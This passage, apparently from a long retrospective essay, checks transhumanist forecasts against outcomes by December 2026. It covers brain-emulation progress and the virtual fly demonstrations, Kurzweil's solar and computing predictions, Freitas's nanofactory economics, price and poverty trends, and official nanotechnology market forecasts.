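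The largest piece of mouse brain that researchers have reconstructed in full detail is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres. The largest human sample is also about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 percent of the brain. When Zanichelli and colleagues wrote, people had fully checked 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons identified in it.

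By the same review's estimate, the inflation-adjusted cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the original worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, the 70 million neurons of a mouse would cost $7 billion and the 86 billion of a human would cost $8.6 trillion. The real cost with today's methods would probably be higher, because mammalian neurons are larger and have more complicated shapes.

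To map a human brain for $1 billion, researchers would have to cut the cost per neuron by a further factor of more than 8,000, to about a cent. At the average rate since 1986, a factor of ten every 17 or 18 years, that would take about 70 years. This is probably too pessimistic. The latest AI software makes at most a tenth as many of the most important errors as earlier versions, and human checking has been one of the largest expenses. Another method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue so that synapses are visible under cheaper light microscopes. Researchers using it can also label each neuron with a molecular barcode, which helps software match fragments of the same cell.

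Mapping may therefore speed up. Either way, the cost per neuron is the figure to track, and the roadmap does not forecast it. Sandberg and Bostrom did say that the technologies specific to emulation, such as scanning large volumes of tissue, were the hardest to predict because so few people worked on them. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that even now fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

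### From a map to a working model

A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect and how many synapses they share. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault lists some of what such a diagram leaves out: the strength of each synapse, the delay before a signal crosses it, and the electrical properties of each neuron. Modellers have to guess these values, take them from other experiments or adjust them until the model gives sensible results. Biologists have had the worm's wiring for forty years, but the roadmap noted in 2008 that they lacked good electrical measurements of its tiny neurons.

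Recordings from living animals can supply some of the missing numbers and show whether a finished model behaves correctly. But Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody had recorded 95 percent of the neurons in any animal in enough detail to tell them apart. The full report uses a 90 percent threshold, with the same result. The best recordings cover about 80 percent of the brain in zebrafish larvae, about half the neurons in the worm, and about a million neurons, or roughly 1 percent, in mice.

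Even these recordings are limited. Most track calcium, which rises when a neuron is active, and take one to 30 readings a second, which is usually too slow to catch individual spikes. They last minutes or hours, and the animal's head normally has to be held still. Researchers have to record the brain while it is working, so they can't take as long as they need, as they can when imaging a dead brain under a microscope. The amount of data they can record at once has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, but in mammals this growth may run into physical limits.

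Emulating a mammal will therefore probably require researchers to deduce function from structure, the approach hoped for in the roadmap. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend learning to do this in worms, flies and fish, where one team can record activity and map the wiring, and then applying the same rules to a scanned mammal brain. They found that datasets combining activity and wiring from the same individual were "exceptionally rare". Google and its collaborators have since released a preliminary one for a zebrafish larva, called Fish Fire&Wire. It may matter more for emulation than the larger fly map, because researchers can use it to test whether a model built from one animal's wiring predicts that animal's activity.

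The best evidence for the roadmap's approach is a model of the fly brain that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties and set the strength of each connection to its number of synapses times one constant for the whole brain, which they chose by trial and error. This is about as crude as a spiking model can be. Yet when they activated the neurons that detect sugar, the model correctly predicted activity in the feeding circuit, and it did something similar for grooming.

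So wiring alone carries a lot of information about function, at least in flies. Mineault argues that it may carry less in mammals, because the mammalian cortex depends much more on learning, while fly brains are very similar between individuals and much of what they do is built into the wiring. A person's memories might lie largely in differences in synaptic strength that a count of connections would miss.

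### The virtual fly

Shiu is now head of engineering at Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup. In March 2026 it released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and eats. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced: "We've uploaded a fruit fly." A few days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained how the system works:

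1. When something happens in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar or dust settling on an antenna, the software activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. Shiu's brain model, with about 140,000 neurons, runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. The software reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands from the brain towards the body, and converts it into instructions such as "turn" or "groom".
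4. Controllers in the virtual body carry out the instructions. Researchers had already trained these controllers to imitate real flies.
5. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the cycle starts again.

In a real fly, more than 1,000 neurons carry commands down from the brain, and about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn those commands into leg movements. Eon used only a handful of the neurons that carry commands and left out the ones in the nerve cord. The team chose by hand how strongly some signals would affect the body. The company calls the visual system that flickers in the video "decorative" because it has little effect on what the simulated fly does. The model also has no hunger and does not learn.

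Eon was open about these limits, but many more people saw the announcement than read the explanation. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, mainly objects that the body could already walk and groom. A three-line script that made it groom when dusty, eat when it found sugar and otherwise walk forward would have produced much the same video. The behaviour in the video is therefore no evidence that the brain model works.

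Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her team connected a model of the worm's connectome to a virtual fly body. They used reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, to link the worm's motor neurons to the fly's legs, and the fly walked. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes other neuroscientists who think a randomly wired network might do as well. The experiment shows that a brain model can't be judged by whether its virtual body walks. It doesn't show that the fly's own wiring is useless, since Shiu's earlier predictions used no such training. Shiu largely accepted the point about walking and said he might prefer to call Eon's fly "a digital twin or an embodied model".

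Andregg argued in his defence that uploading comes in degrees. The roadmap partly supports him, because it also sets out levels of success. The lowest are a list of the brain's parts, a complete scan and a database combining them. Next comes an emulation that shows a substantial range of the basic activity typical of the species, then one with the species' full range of behaviour and learning, and then one that resembles a particular individual more than any other. Eon's fly has most of a database and a few behaviours, which is some way short of an upload, since that word implies reproducing an individual fly.

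After the male fly connectome was released in September, programmers posted another round of videos showing fly brains playing computer games, including *Doom*, *Minecraft* and the rhythm game *Beat Saber*. Mineault looked at the demonstrations whose code he could find. He concluded that flies have not been uploaded and that most of the demonstrations don't show a complete loop from the senses through the brain to movement. The *Beat Saber* fly, for example, had been trained so heavily on one song that it couldn't play others, and it made little use of what it saw. In other projects, programmers had trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, and the controller could have done the task by itself.

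He is right, however "upload" is defined. The roadmap proposed training an animal, scanning its brain and checking whether the emulation remembers what the animal learned. None of these systems could pass that test, and no script or borrowed controller could pass it unless someone programmed in the answer. The male connectome does remove one obstacle, because modellers can now include the nerve cord instead of steering a pre-trained body with a handful of signals.

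Eon next aims to simulate the connectome of a mouse, according to Gizmodo's *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind Uploading?* The hardware should be within reach, because a simple model of a mouse brain needs only one or two terabytes of memory, which four to seven of the latest AI chips can hold, but no one has mapped the connectome yet.

### Kurzweil and Markram

Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second by 2020. In September 2020, Nvidia released a $699 graphics card that could do about 3 × 10^13 operations per second, or roughly 4 × 10^13 for $1,000, which is more than 200 times slower than he predicted. Counting the much simpler 8-bit operations common in AI would still leave it more than ten times short. More than four years later, the RTX 5090 offered only about 5 × 10^13 ordinary operations per second for $1,000.

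Kurzweil's forecast of "effective models for all of the brain" by the mid-2020s has also failed. "Effective" is a flexible word, but it has to mean more than a model of the right size, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe the existing models of human and mouse brains as proofs of concept. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, though questions remain about whether it is feasible or useful. A model trained to reproduce recordings would be a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, because it needn't work the way the brain does inside, but it could still satisfy Kurzweil's forecast some years late.

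The neuroscientist Henry Markram, who had started the Blue Brain Project at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne in 2005, made the boldest prediction with a deadline. At a TED conference in Oxford in July 2009, he said that his field could build a working model of the human brain within ten years. In 2013 the European Commission chose his Human Brain Project as one of two "flagship" programmes, with a budget of about €1 billion over a decade.

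Many neuroscientists thought the plan was premature. In 2014 several hundred of them signed an open letter that criticised the project's aims and management and threatened a boycott. After a mediator's review, the project replaced Markram's small executive board in 2015 and put more emphasis on shared tools and databases. It ended in September 2023 after spending about €600 million. It produced detailed brain atlases and a computing platform for neuroscientists, but did not simulate a human brain.

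In 2015, Markram's own group published its main result, a detailed model of about 31,000 neurons in a small piece of a young rat's cortex. A human brain has almost three million times as many neurons. The funding shortfall of a little under half can't explain a gap that large.

His approach also skipped the roadmap's first step, which was to scan one brain and copy its connections. His group instead measured samples of neurons and used statistical rules to estimate how cells of those types would connect. This produces a typical piece of cortex, which may be useful for research but can't reproduce a particular brain. The Human Brain Project is therefore a poor test of whether money would have brought emulation closer. Much of its funding went to other things, and the fly connectome, which did follow the roadmap, came from a separate and more patient effort.

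| Forecast | Date due | Result by December 2026 | Delay ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markram, 2009: working model of the human brain | 2019 | Missed | 1.7 |
| Kurzweil, 2005: 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000 | 2020 | Missed | 1.4 |
| Kurzweil, 2005: effective models for all of the brain | Mid-2020s | Missed | 1.1 |
| Hanson, 2008: computers and scans good enough for emulation | "A few decades" | Open | – |
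| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008: emulation of simple mammals | About 2030–2040 | Open | – |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008: human emulation possible | "Before mid-century" | Open | – |

### The dates still open

Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation "should be possible before mid-century" if level 5 models are detailed enough, with simple mammals one or two decades earlier. Both forecasts are still open, and nobody yet knows whether level 5 is enough.

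The hardware could still arrive just in time. If computing per dollar keeps improving tenfold every 6.2 years, a machine that costs as much as Frontier will reach the 10^22 operations a second needed for a level 5 human model in about 2047. A mouse has about a thousandth as many synapses as a human, so a machine at that price could run the equivalent mouse model in about 2028.

Scanning looks harder. To emulate a mouse by 2040, researchers would have to go from scanning 0.2 percent of its brain to scanning all of it in 14 years, and also learn to deduce how its neurons respond. Scanning the whole brain is plausible with enough money. It would cost billions of dollars at today's prices, and perhaps far less in future. Nobody can estimate what learning to deduce the neurons' responses would cost. Emulating a human by 2050 seems unlikely, because it would require doing both on a scale about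 a thousand times larger, within a decade of the mouse. Hanson had at least allowed for delays in modelling brain cells.

Another date cited for human emulation, 2064, comes from a working paper Sandberg wrote in 2014, six years after the roadmap. He built a simple model of how the field might develop and ran it many times with random values for the quantities he was unsure of, including the computing power an emulation would need and the time scanning and neuroscience would take. His central estimate was 2064, with a wide spread on either side.

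## Did energy and goods become as cheap as forecast?

Solar power became cheap and has grown almost as fast as Kurzweil expected, but it still supplies less than 2 percent of the world's energy. Nobody has built a nanofactory, so the prices of household goods have not fallen towards the cost of their raw materials. Electronics became far cheaper, while rent, tuition and hospital care became more expensive. The world economy has kept growing at about 3 percent a year. Extreme poverty has fallen by about 70 percent since 2000, but the technologies transhumanists had in mind contributed little to this.

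The forecasters often treated three claims as one: that a technology would become cheap, that it would spread, and that scarcity would end as a result. Solar panels are cheap, and solar is growing faster than any other major energy source, but energy scarcity has not ended. Some regions introduced emergency measures to save energy in 2026 because of the crisis in the Middle East, according to Xinhua's *Global electricity demand to accelerate as renewables become largest electricity source* (2026).

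### Kurzweil's solar forecasts

At first Kurzweil based his hopes for solar power on nanotechnology. In a 2005 talk, *The Accelerating Power of Technology*, he called existing panels "heavy, expensive and very inefficient" and looked instead to nano-engineered designs that researchers had analysed only in theory. He wrote in *The Singularity Is Near* (quoted in Enderby, 2010) that panels made by molecular nanotechnology could ultimately cost "a penny per square meter", but gave no date for that price. In *The near-term inevitability of radical life extension and expansion* (Kurzweil, 2006), he wrote that nano-engineered panels and fuel cells would be able to meet all human energy needs "in the late 2020s".

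By 2008 he had served with Google co-founder Larry Page on an expert panel about the century's great engineering challenges, and he was extrapolating from the growth of solar power. Live Science's *Solar Power to Rule in 20 Years, Futurists Say* quotes his reasoning that solar use was doubling every two years and would therefore grow about 1,000-fold in twenty years, enough to meet "100 percent of our energy needs".

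In an interview with Feeney (2011) for the environmental magazine Grist, Kurzweil said that solar supplied half a percent of the world's energy and so needed only eight more doublings, or 16 years, to meet all demand. He added a couple of doublings for rising demand and settled on 20 years. CleanTechnica's *Futurist Ray Kurzweil Predicts Solar Industry Dominance In 12 Years* (2016) reports that in 2016 he put the share at 2 percent, "right on schedule".

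| Forecast | Solar's share at the time, by his account | Doublings needed | All energy from solar by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006, in Kurzweil | Not given | Not given | Late 2020s |
| 2008, in Live Science | About 1%, including wind | 10 | 2028 |
| 2011, in Feeney | 0.5% | 8, or 10 with rising demand | 2027, or 2031 |
| 2016, in CleanTechnica | 2% | 6 | 2028 |

Kurzweil has been unusually consistent about these dates, whereas he has postponed his forecast for nanobots by about a decade. Fortune's *Solar will dominate energy within 12 years* (2016) noted that six doublings of 2 percent would give solar 128 percent of the market. That rounding is harmless, but the starting figures are a much bigger problem.

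### Working through the doublings

Starting from 0.5 percent in 2011 and doubling every two years, solar should have reached 64 percent of the world's energy by 2025. The actual figure depends on how one counts energy:

| Solar's share in 2025 | |
|---|---|
| Kurzweil's 2011 forecast, after seven doublings | 64% |
| Of electricity | 8.7% |
| Of useful energy, at most | About 5% |
| Of total energy supply | About 1.7% |

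The electricity figure comes from the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), which also puts total energy supply at just over 600 exajoules. Solar's 2,778 terawatt-hours equal 10 exajoules, or 1.7 percent of that total.

That last measure understates solar's share because it counts all the heat in coal, oil and gas, but only the electricity that comes out of a solar panel. Evans and Nam (2026), in *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source*, explain that engines and power stations lose roughly two-thirds of primary energy as waste heat. If the world puts only about 200 exajoules to use, solar's 10 make up 5 percent. Even on this generous count, the forecast was more than ten times too high.

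Solar output has come surprisingly close to doubling every two years, so the growth rate was not the main mistake. Solar generated about 12 terawatt-hours in 2008, and output had grown about 230-fold by 2025, doubling every 2.2 years. A sceptical post by Econlib (2008) said it would take great luck for solar to average a doubling every two years for two decades.

Kurzweil overstated solar's starting share, so his forecast would have failed even if the doublings had arrived exactly on time. In 2010 solar panels generated about 32 terawatt-hours, which was 0.15 percent of the world's electricity and about 0.02 percent of its energy. His figure of 0.5 percent was three times too high for electricity and more than twenty times too high for energy. Making up a factor of twenty takes more than four doublings, or about nine years at the rate he assumed. The 2008 version has the same flaw. A thousand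 times 12 terawatt-hours is 12,000, which would be about 38 percent of today's electricity but only 7 percent of today's energy supply.

He could have noticed this in 2016. Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) puts solar output in 2015 at 256 terawatt-hours. That was about 1 percent of electricity and less than 0.2 percent of energy, both well below 2 percent.

Growth has also slowed since he made the forecasts. Ember, an energy think tank, finds that solar now doubles about every three years. Matching today's total energy supply would take nearly six more doublings, which at that pace would happen around 2043. For a forecast of 2031, the delay ratio would be 1.6. But Xinhua reports that the International Energy Agency expects solar to add about 600 terawatt-hours in 2026, roughly the same as in 2025. If solar kept adding 600 terawatt-hours a year, matching today's supply would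 take more than 250 years. The actual time probably falls well between these two estimates, but two years of flat additions are too few to show where.

Kurzweil's deadlines run from 2027 to 2031, so the forecasts are still open. But solar won't meet the last deadline, because it would have to grow nearly 60-fold within five years.

Solar has still spread quickly by ordinary standards. It accounted for 27 percent of the growth in world energy demand in 2025, more than any other source, according to pv magazine USA's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026). In Pakistan, solar's share of electricity rose from 3 percent to 22 percent in four years, and the government cancelled shipments of natural gas, according to Ember's *Energy Institute Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). But solar has mostly added to the energy supply rather than replacing other fuels. Evans and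 Nam note that coal, oil and gas all reached record highs in 2025.

### Silicon did the work

In 2008 Kurzweil told EarthSky that power from "these old traditional solar panels" cost three or four times as much as power from fossil fuels. It was these traditional panels that became cheap. About 98 percent of panels made today use crystalline silicon, the material of the first practical solar cell in 1954. Manufacturers cut costs by building bigger factories, slicing the silicon thinner and gradually raising efficiency. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that electricity from new large solar plants cost about 90 percent less in 2024 than in 2010.

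Kurzweil had also said in 2008 that solar could compete with fossil fuels within five years. It did so in some sunny places by the mid-2010s and across much of the world a few years later. His forecast was slightly early, but better than most at the time.

Kurzweil's explanation for the trend held up less well. The best modern cells contain layers a few nanometres thick, so nanotechnology in the broad sense played a part, but the new kind of panel he described did not replace silicon. Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin backed Nanosolar, a Californian company that printed solar cells with an ink of nanoparticles. It raised hundreds of millions of dollars and collapsed in 2013, largely because silicon had become so cheap. Investors could have made money on the trend Kurzweil forecast and still lost it on the technology he expected to drive that trend.

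At recent factory prices of roughly 10 cents per watt, a square metre of silicon panel costs about $20, or 2,000 times the forecast "penny per square meter".

Kurzweil expected microscopic, nano-engineered fuel cells to store solar energy, but ordinary batteries are storing it instead. Their installed cost fell by 95 percent between 2010 and 2025, from $2,634 to $140 per kilowatt-hour, according to pv magazine's *Battery boom brings round-the-clock solar closer, Ember says* (2026). In the first half of 2026, solar met more than a quarter of the world's electricity demand around midday but still almost none between 8 p.m. and 5 a.m. The batteries being installed this year could in theory move 34 percent of the new daily solar output to other hours, up from 4 percent in 2021.

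Cheap solar panels haven't yet made electricity cheap for households. American households paid an average of about 9.5 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2005 and about 17 cents in 2025, so the price rose somewhat more than general inflation. Their bills also cover power lines, fuel, maintenance and plants that run after dark, and none of these costs has fallen the way panel prices have.

### Goods for a dollar a kilogram

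The most careful estimate of what nanofactory goods would cost is by Freitas (2006), in *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory*. He imagined a 10-kilogram household machine that sells for $4,400, makes a kilogram of products an hour and runs half the time for ten years. Over its life it would produce about 44,000 kilograms, and each kilogram would cost:

- $0.10 for the machine itself
- $0.70 for feedstock gas, which he called optimistic, since propane then cost $0.90 at retail
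- $0.20 for taxes, licences, design fees and financing

The total is $1, compared with his figures of $100 per kilogram for good shoes and $1,000 for a good laptop. Bread and meat cost $3 to $5, so food prices had much less room to fall. He compared farming to a kind of nanotechnology, in which plant and animal cells already do most of the production work.

Freitas also expected manufacturers and governments to stop households from using nanofactories to make more nanofactories. A machine might cost $10 to build and still sell for $4,400, because no company would sell a product that destroyed its own market. This makes the forecast much less radical, since self-copying was supposed to make everything cheap, and Freitas, one of its leading advocates, thought ordinary buyers would never get it.

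He had a precedent for such a fall in prices. In 1884 aluminium was a precious metal at $16 a pound, and people used it for fine tableware. Two years later, chemists found a way to extract it with electricity, and by 1914 it cost 19 cents a pound. The price had become more than 80 times lower in thirty years, but it settled near the cost of the electricity, which limits how far such a fall can go.

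The 2006 estimate covers the 20 years after nanofactories go on sale, but has no start date. The only schedule comes from the funded programme that Freitas described a year later, so the forecast is untested. Kurzweil's grander promise of products on demand is also untested, because it would have needed the same machines.

### What happened to prices

American prices since 2005 show what happened without nanofactories. These approximate figures come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics:

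| | Change, 2005–2025 |
|---|---|
| Televisions | Down more than 90% |
| Groceries | Up 65% |
| All consumer prices | Up 65% |
| Medical care | Up 80% |
| Hourly pay of ordinary workers | Up 95% |
| Rent | Up 100% |
| College tuition | Up 100% |
| Hospital services | Up about 150% |

The recorded fall in television prices partly reflects better quality. Government statisticians record a price cut when a shop sells a larger, sharper screen for the same money, so the fall doesn't mean that anyone could furnish a living room for a tenth of what it cost in 2005. Still, electronics are the only category here whose prices fell roughly as transhumanists expected.

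The remaining prices are best compared with wages. Grocery prices rose less than wages, so an hour's work now buys about 18 percent more food. Rent and tuition take about as many hours of work as they did twenty years ago, and hospital care takes more. These are large parts of most people's budgets, and molecular manufacturing would have done little to lower them, because hospitals spend mostly on staff and rent depends heavily on location.

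Other countries differ, particularly where the state pays for health care or universities. But electronics have become cheaper almost everywhere, and services that need a lot of skilled labour generally haven't.

### Growth and poverty

In 2008, Hanson forecast that the whole economy could one day double in a week to a month. Even doubling monthly would make it about 4,000 times larger after a year. Since 2000, world output has taken about 24 years to double, and annual growth has not gone much above 6 percent. The highest growth, in 2021, was a rebound from the pandemic.

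Ordinary growth in 2026 doesn't refute him, because he dated the change to "around 2075" and didn't expect a gradual build-up. In his IEEE Spectrum article, he wrote that if the transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling annually within three years of the first unusual growth, and might grow a millionfold in the two years after that. But almost every other theory also predicts ordinary growth in 2026, so it doesn't favour his.

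The date looks too early. Even at his own rate of one doubling every 15 years, the six remaining doublings would take until the late 2090s. The Energy Institute states that the economy has grown 14-fold in 75 years, or one doubling about every 20 years. At that rate, the doublings would take until about 2128.

That is closer to his view a decade earlier. *Is a singularity just around the corner* (Hanson, 1998) used historical trends to suggest that fast growth might begin in "roughly another century and a half", or about 2150, unless some new technology brought it forward. The two papers use different arguments, but both draw on the history of growth and their dates are 75 years apart, so that history can't support a precise forecast.

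The published article also overstates Hanson's confidence. He complained on his blog that its opening has him expecting a break "more dramatic than" the farming and industrial revolutions. His last draft had said only that a break "just as dramatic" may come.

The forecasts were right about the direction of poverty. Kurzweil (2006), in *Reinventing Humanity*, promised that with nanotechnology "world hunger and poverty will be solved", and elsewhere that year he wrote that poverty would "decline and ultimately vanish". He gave no date in either statement. According to the World Bank, 29 percent of people lived in extreme poverty in 2000 and 8.5 percent in 2024, based on a poverty line of $2.15 a day in 2017 prices. In 2025 the Bank raised the line to $3 a day in 2021 prices, which puts the share at about 10 percent, or some 800 million people.

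Most of the improvement came from ordinary economic growth in Asia, especially in China and India, where hundreds of millions of people moved into better-paid work. Progress has been much slower since the mid-2010s because a growing share of the remaining poor live in African countries with weak growth or war. Kurzweil deserves some credit for being optimistic when many people wrongly believed that poverty was getting worse. But the mechanism he predicted played no part in the fall in poverty, so the fall is not evidence for it.

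### Why cheap goods don't end scarcity

Freitas's own figures show how little even a working nanofactory would do to end scarcity. In 2005, durable goods such as cars and furniture made up 12.8 percent of American consumer spending, non-durable goods such as food and fuel made up 29 percent, and services made up the other 58.2 percent. He assumed that durables would become 100 times cheaper and non-durables five times cheaper. What had cost a household $100 would then cost:

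0.13 + 5.80 + 58.20 = $64.13

The household could buy about 56 percent more than before. This is a large gain, but income growth of 2 percent a year would achieve the same in 22 years. The gain from nanofactories would come on top of ordinary growth, and this calculation leaves out the pleasure of owning many more things, or things nobody can make today. Even so, the gain would not come close to ending scarcity.

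Freitas assumed that service prices would meanwhile keep rising, by 4 percent a year. He calculated that after twenty years services would take up 95.5 percent of consumer spending, and durable goods 0.1 percent. Overall prices would still rise by 1.4 percent a year. US consumer spending has already shifted slightly in this direction, with services growing from about 65 percent of the total in 2005 to about 69 percent in 2025, by the government's current definitions.

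The economist William Baumol explained in the 1960s why services behave this way. Performing a Beethoven string quartet takes as many players and as many minutes as it did in 1800. But as factories become more productive and raise wages, concert halls have to pay more too, to keep players who could work elsewhere. The price of a concert therefore rises even though performing it has become no less efficient. Much the same is true of nursing, teaching and childcare. Freitas also suggested that people who can make most of what they need at home may want higher wages to work for anyone else.

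Hanson's answer was to make workers cheap. If emulated brains could do the nursing and teaching, or at least the parts that people don't insist on getting from a human, the price of services would fall too. He understood this aspect of abundance better than the nanotechnologists did, writing that human time is the "one permanent shortage in our entire economy".

Cheap labour would still leave a shortage of land. Freitas thought that diamond-like materials might make a house ten times cheaper to build, but that buyers would spend much of the saving on bidding up the price of plots in desirable places. He suggested that cheap solar panels would likewise drive up the price of the empty land beneath them until much of the advantage had gone. The argument works better for houses, because space near the centre of London is limited, whereas empty land is plentiful and competition between power companies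 would tend to push the price of electricity down. Hanson expected land to stay scarce even through an explosion of growth. He pictured billions of tiny robots packed into skyscrapers and paying rents that most humans could not afford.

Laws cause part of this shortage. Many cities forbid tall buildings where people most want to live, and changing those rules would lower rents without any new technology. But no rule can put everyone in the best location, or give everyone what economists call positional goods, whose value depends on other people not having them. Only one person in ten can be in the richest tenth, and a university that admitted everybody would stop being selective. When everything else becomes cheap, people have more money left to compete for these things, which raises their prices.

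Poverty could end even if some goods remained scarce, because a person can stop being poor without owning a house in central London. Kurzweil's promise about poverty would come true if food, shelter, medicine and power became cheap enough for everyone.

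## Did critics, officials and other forecasters do better?

On nanotechnology, the critics did better than the transhumanists. Government officials also did better on paper. Their best-known forecast, a market worth $1 trillion by 2015, came true two years early, but they reached that total by counting the full price of products that contained very little nanotechnology. Other long-range forecasters have about the same record as Kurzweil, and he may still turn out to be more accurate than the experts on AI.

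### Roco's four generations

Mihail Roco of the US National Science Foundation proposed the National Nanotechnology Initiative at the White House in March 1999 and later chaired the committee that ran it. He used "nanotechnology" broadly, to mean work at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, and expected products to arrive in four generations. He gave the dates below to the National Research Council for its 2006 review, and most of the examples come from Scientific American's *Nanotechnology's Future*.

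| Generation | Start | Examples | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive nanostructures | 2001 | Zinc oxide particles in sunscreen, reinforcing fibres | Arrived |
| Active nanostructures | 2005 | Transistors, particles that release a drug at diseased tissue | Arrived, though nanoscale transistors were already on sale |
| Nanosystems | 2010 | Components that assemble themselves into three-dimensional circuits | Mostly missed: three-dimensional chips are common, but factories build them layer by layer |
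| Molecular nanosystems | 2015 | Single molecules that work as devices, extremely small computers and robots | In laboratories only |

Roco's dates for the last two generations varied. In a March 2005 talk, according to the Foresight Institute's *NNI plans for 3D nanosystems, molecular nanosystems*, he put the start of both five years later and the peak of the fourth in 2030. The Scientific American article puts molecular nanosystems "after 2015-2020".

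The dates are also easier to meet than they look, because they mark the start of industrial prototyping, as *The long view of nanotechnology development* (Roco, 2011) explains. A generation can therefore "arrive" long before anyone can buy its products. *National Nanotechnology Initiative at 20 years* (Roco, 2023) counts all four generations as having arrived by 2020.

Roco's date for the fourth generation was about right only if a laboratory experiment counts as a prototype. Chemists have built molecular motors and moving devices made of DNA, but the article had promised molecular systems that would be much faster than proteins and work in a far wider range of environments, and no manufacturer makes anything like that. If a prototype has to be something a company might put into production, Roco was wrong, much as the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) was.

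Official forecasts weren't always more sober than transhumanist ones. In 2002 the National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce published a report on improving human performance, with Roco as lead author. The journal Nature pointed out that its forecasts included "the transfer of minds between bodies", which it thought belonged in Hollywood. Roco (2020) reproduces the passage in his slides, *NSF nanoscale science and engineering at 20 years of NNI*.

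### What the trillion dollars counted

Roco and his colleagues estimated in 2000 that products using nanotechnology would be worth $1 trillion a year by 2015, and that the field would employ two million people. They relied on conversations with experts at large companies in the United States, Japan and Europe. The National Science Foundation later announced that the world had reached $1 trillion in 2013, citing a Lux Research survey that the foundation had partly funded. Lab Manager's *Market report on emerging nanotechnology now available* reprints the survey's figures of $339 billion for 2010, $731 billion for 2012 and more than $1 trillion for 2013. Reaching the total in 13 years instead of 15 gives a delay ratio of about 0.9, which is better than any transhumanist forecast of a new machine.

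Trillion-dollar forecasts for the nanotechnology market counted the full price of products that contained nanomaterials. Nanowerk's *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype*, written when these forecasts were multiplying, gives an example from the consultancy Cientifica in which a $100 dose of a drug contains 10 cents' worth of nanomaterial, but the full $100 goes into the market figure. By the same method, Lux would count the full price of every Chevrolet Impala because one component contained nanoparticles. Assembly's *Nanotechnology poised to affect manufacturing worldwide* reports that Lux forecast $2.6 trillion in sales of products containing nanotechnology for 2014, but only about $13 billion in sales of basic nanomaterials, or half a percent of the total.

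This method can reasonably be defended for some products. IEEE Spectrum's *Sales figures for nanomaterials constitute just one economic metric of nanotechnology* argues that a few pennies' worth of nanoparticles may be indispensable to a drug. If the drug wouldn't work without them, their price is a poor measure of what they contribute. That defence doesn't extend to a car with nanoparticles in its paint, because the car would run without them. The right measure would be how much more buyers pay for the product than for the best alternative without nanotechnology, but none of these counts uses it.

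Many of the products would also have existed without any nanotechnology programme. The National Research Council cited an estimate by Lux that 92 percent of the $158 billion in nanotechnology revenue in 2004 came from established materials and processes, including strong alloys and microchips, though the council's committee couldn't verify the basis of Lux's figures. Chipmakers had kept shrinking their circuits until the parts were less than 100 nanometres across, and the chips were then counted as nanotechnology. By Roco's count, such chips brought in about $350 billion in 2020.

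Narrower definitions give much smaller totals. Kiley (2023), in *Small science, big impact on the U.S. economy*, reports several for the United States:

| What is counted | Year | US revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that describe nanotechnology research as their main business | 2017 | $42 billion |
| A selected list of nanotechnology companies | 2022 | $67–83 billion |
| The same list plus semiconductors | 2022 | $268–297 billion |
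| Roco's estimate | 2020 | $750 billion |

The second figure is too low, because it leaves out most large companies that also sell other things, including many drug makers and oil refiners. Even so, the two estimates differ ninefold, although both came from people connected with the same government programme, so the definition mattered more than the forecast.

The employment forecast seems to have succeeded too. Roco puts the workforce at 2.38 million in 2013, above the two million forecast for 2015. But he gets this number by dividing revenue by $500,000 per worker, so it is the market estimate in another form and doesn't confirm anything. (By 2007 Cientifica was quoting the original forecast as 200 million workers, a hundred times too many.)

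Later official and commercial forecasts did worse, even by these generous counts. In 2009 Lux Research's *Economy Blunts Nanotech's Growth* cut the firm's forecast for 2015 by 21 percent, to $2.5 trillion. Roco's slides put the market at that level in 2019, so the market took ten years to reach it instead of six, a delay ratio of 1.7. *Nano on reflection* (Bursten, Roco and Yang, 2016) records Roco's 2016 forecast that nanotechnology revenues would exceed 10 percent of US economic output by 2025. His own estimate for 2020 was 3.6 percent. Even if revenues had then grown by 25 percent a year, they would have reached only 7 or 8 percent by 2025. His slides also forecast $30 trillion of new products by 2030, about a quarter of today's world economy, but it is too early to judge that forecast.

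The trillion-dollar forecast was true by its own definition and should count as a hit. But it fails Armstrong's profit test, because an investor who believed it might well have bought shares in carbon nanotube makers. In the same article by Bursten and colleagues, Wei Yang, then head of China's main science foundation, writes that nanotubes, fullerenes and graphene had not met their targets for practical use, and that hopes of disruptive technologies "have not yet been fulfilled".

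As Nanowerk pointed out, none of the market forecasts put a value on building things atom by atom. Their success is therefore no evidence that molecular nanotechnology was on its way, although a reader who saw only the word "nanotechnology" could easily have thought so.

### The critics

Richard Jones was right that a 15-year timeline for the nanofactory wasn't credible. Smalley's prediction of "never" can't be confirmed by any particular date, and experiments have since weakened one of his main reasons for it.

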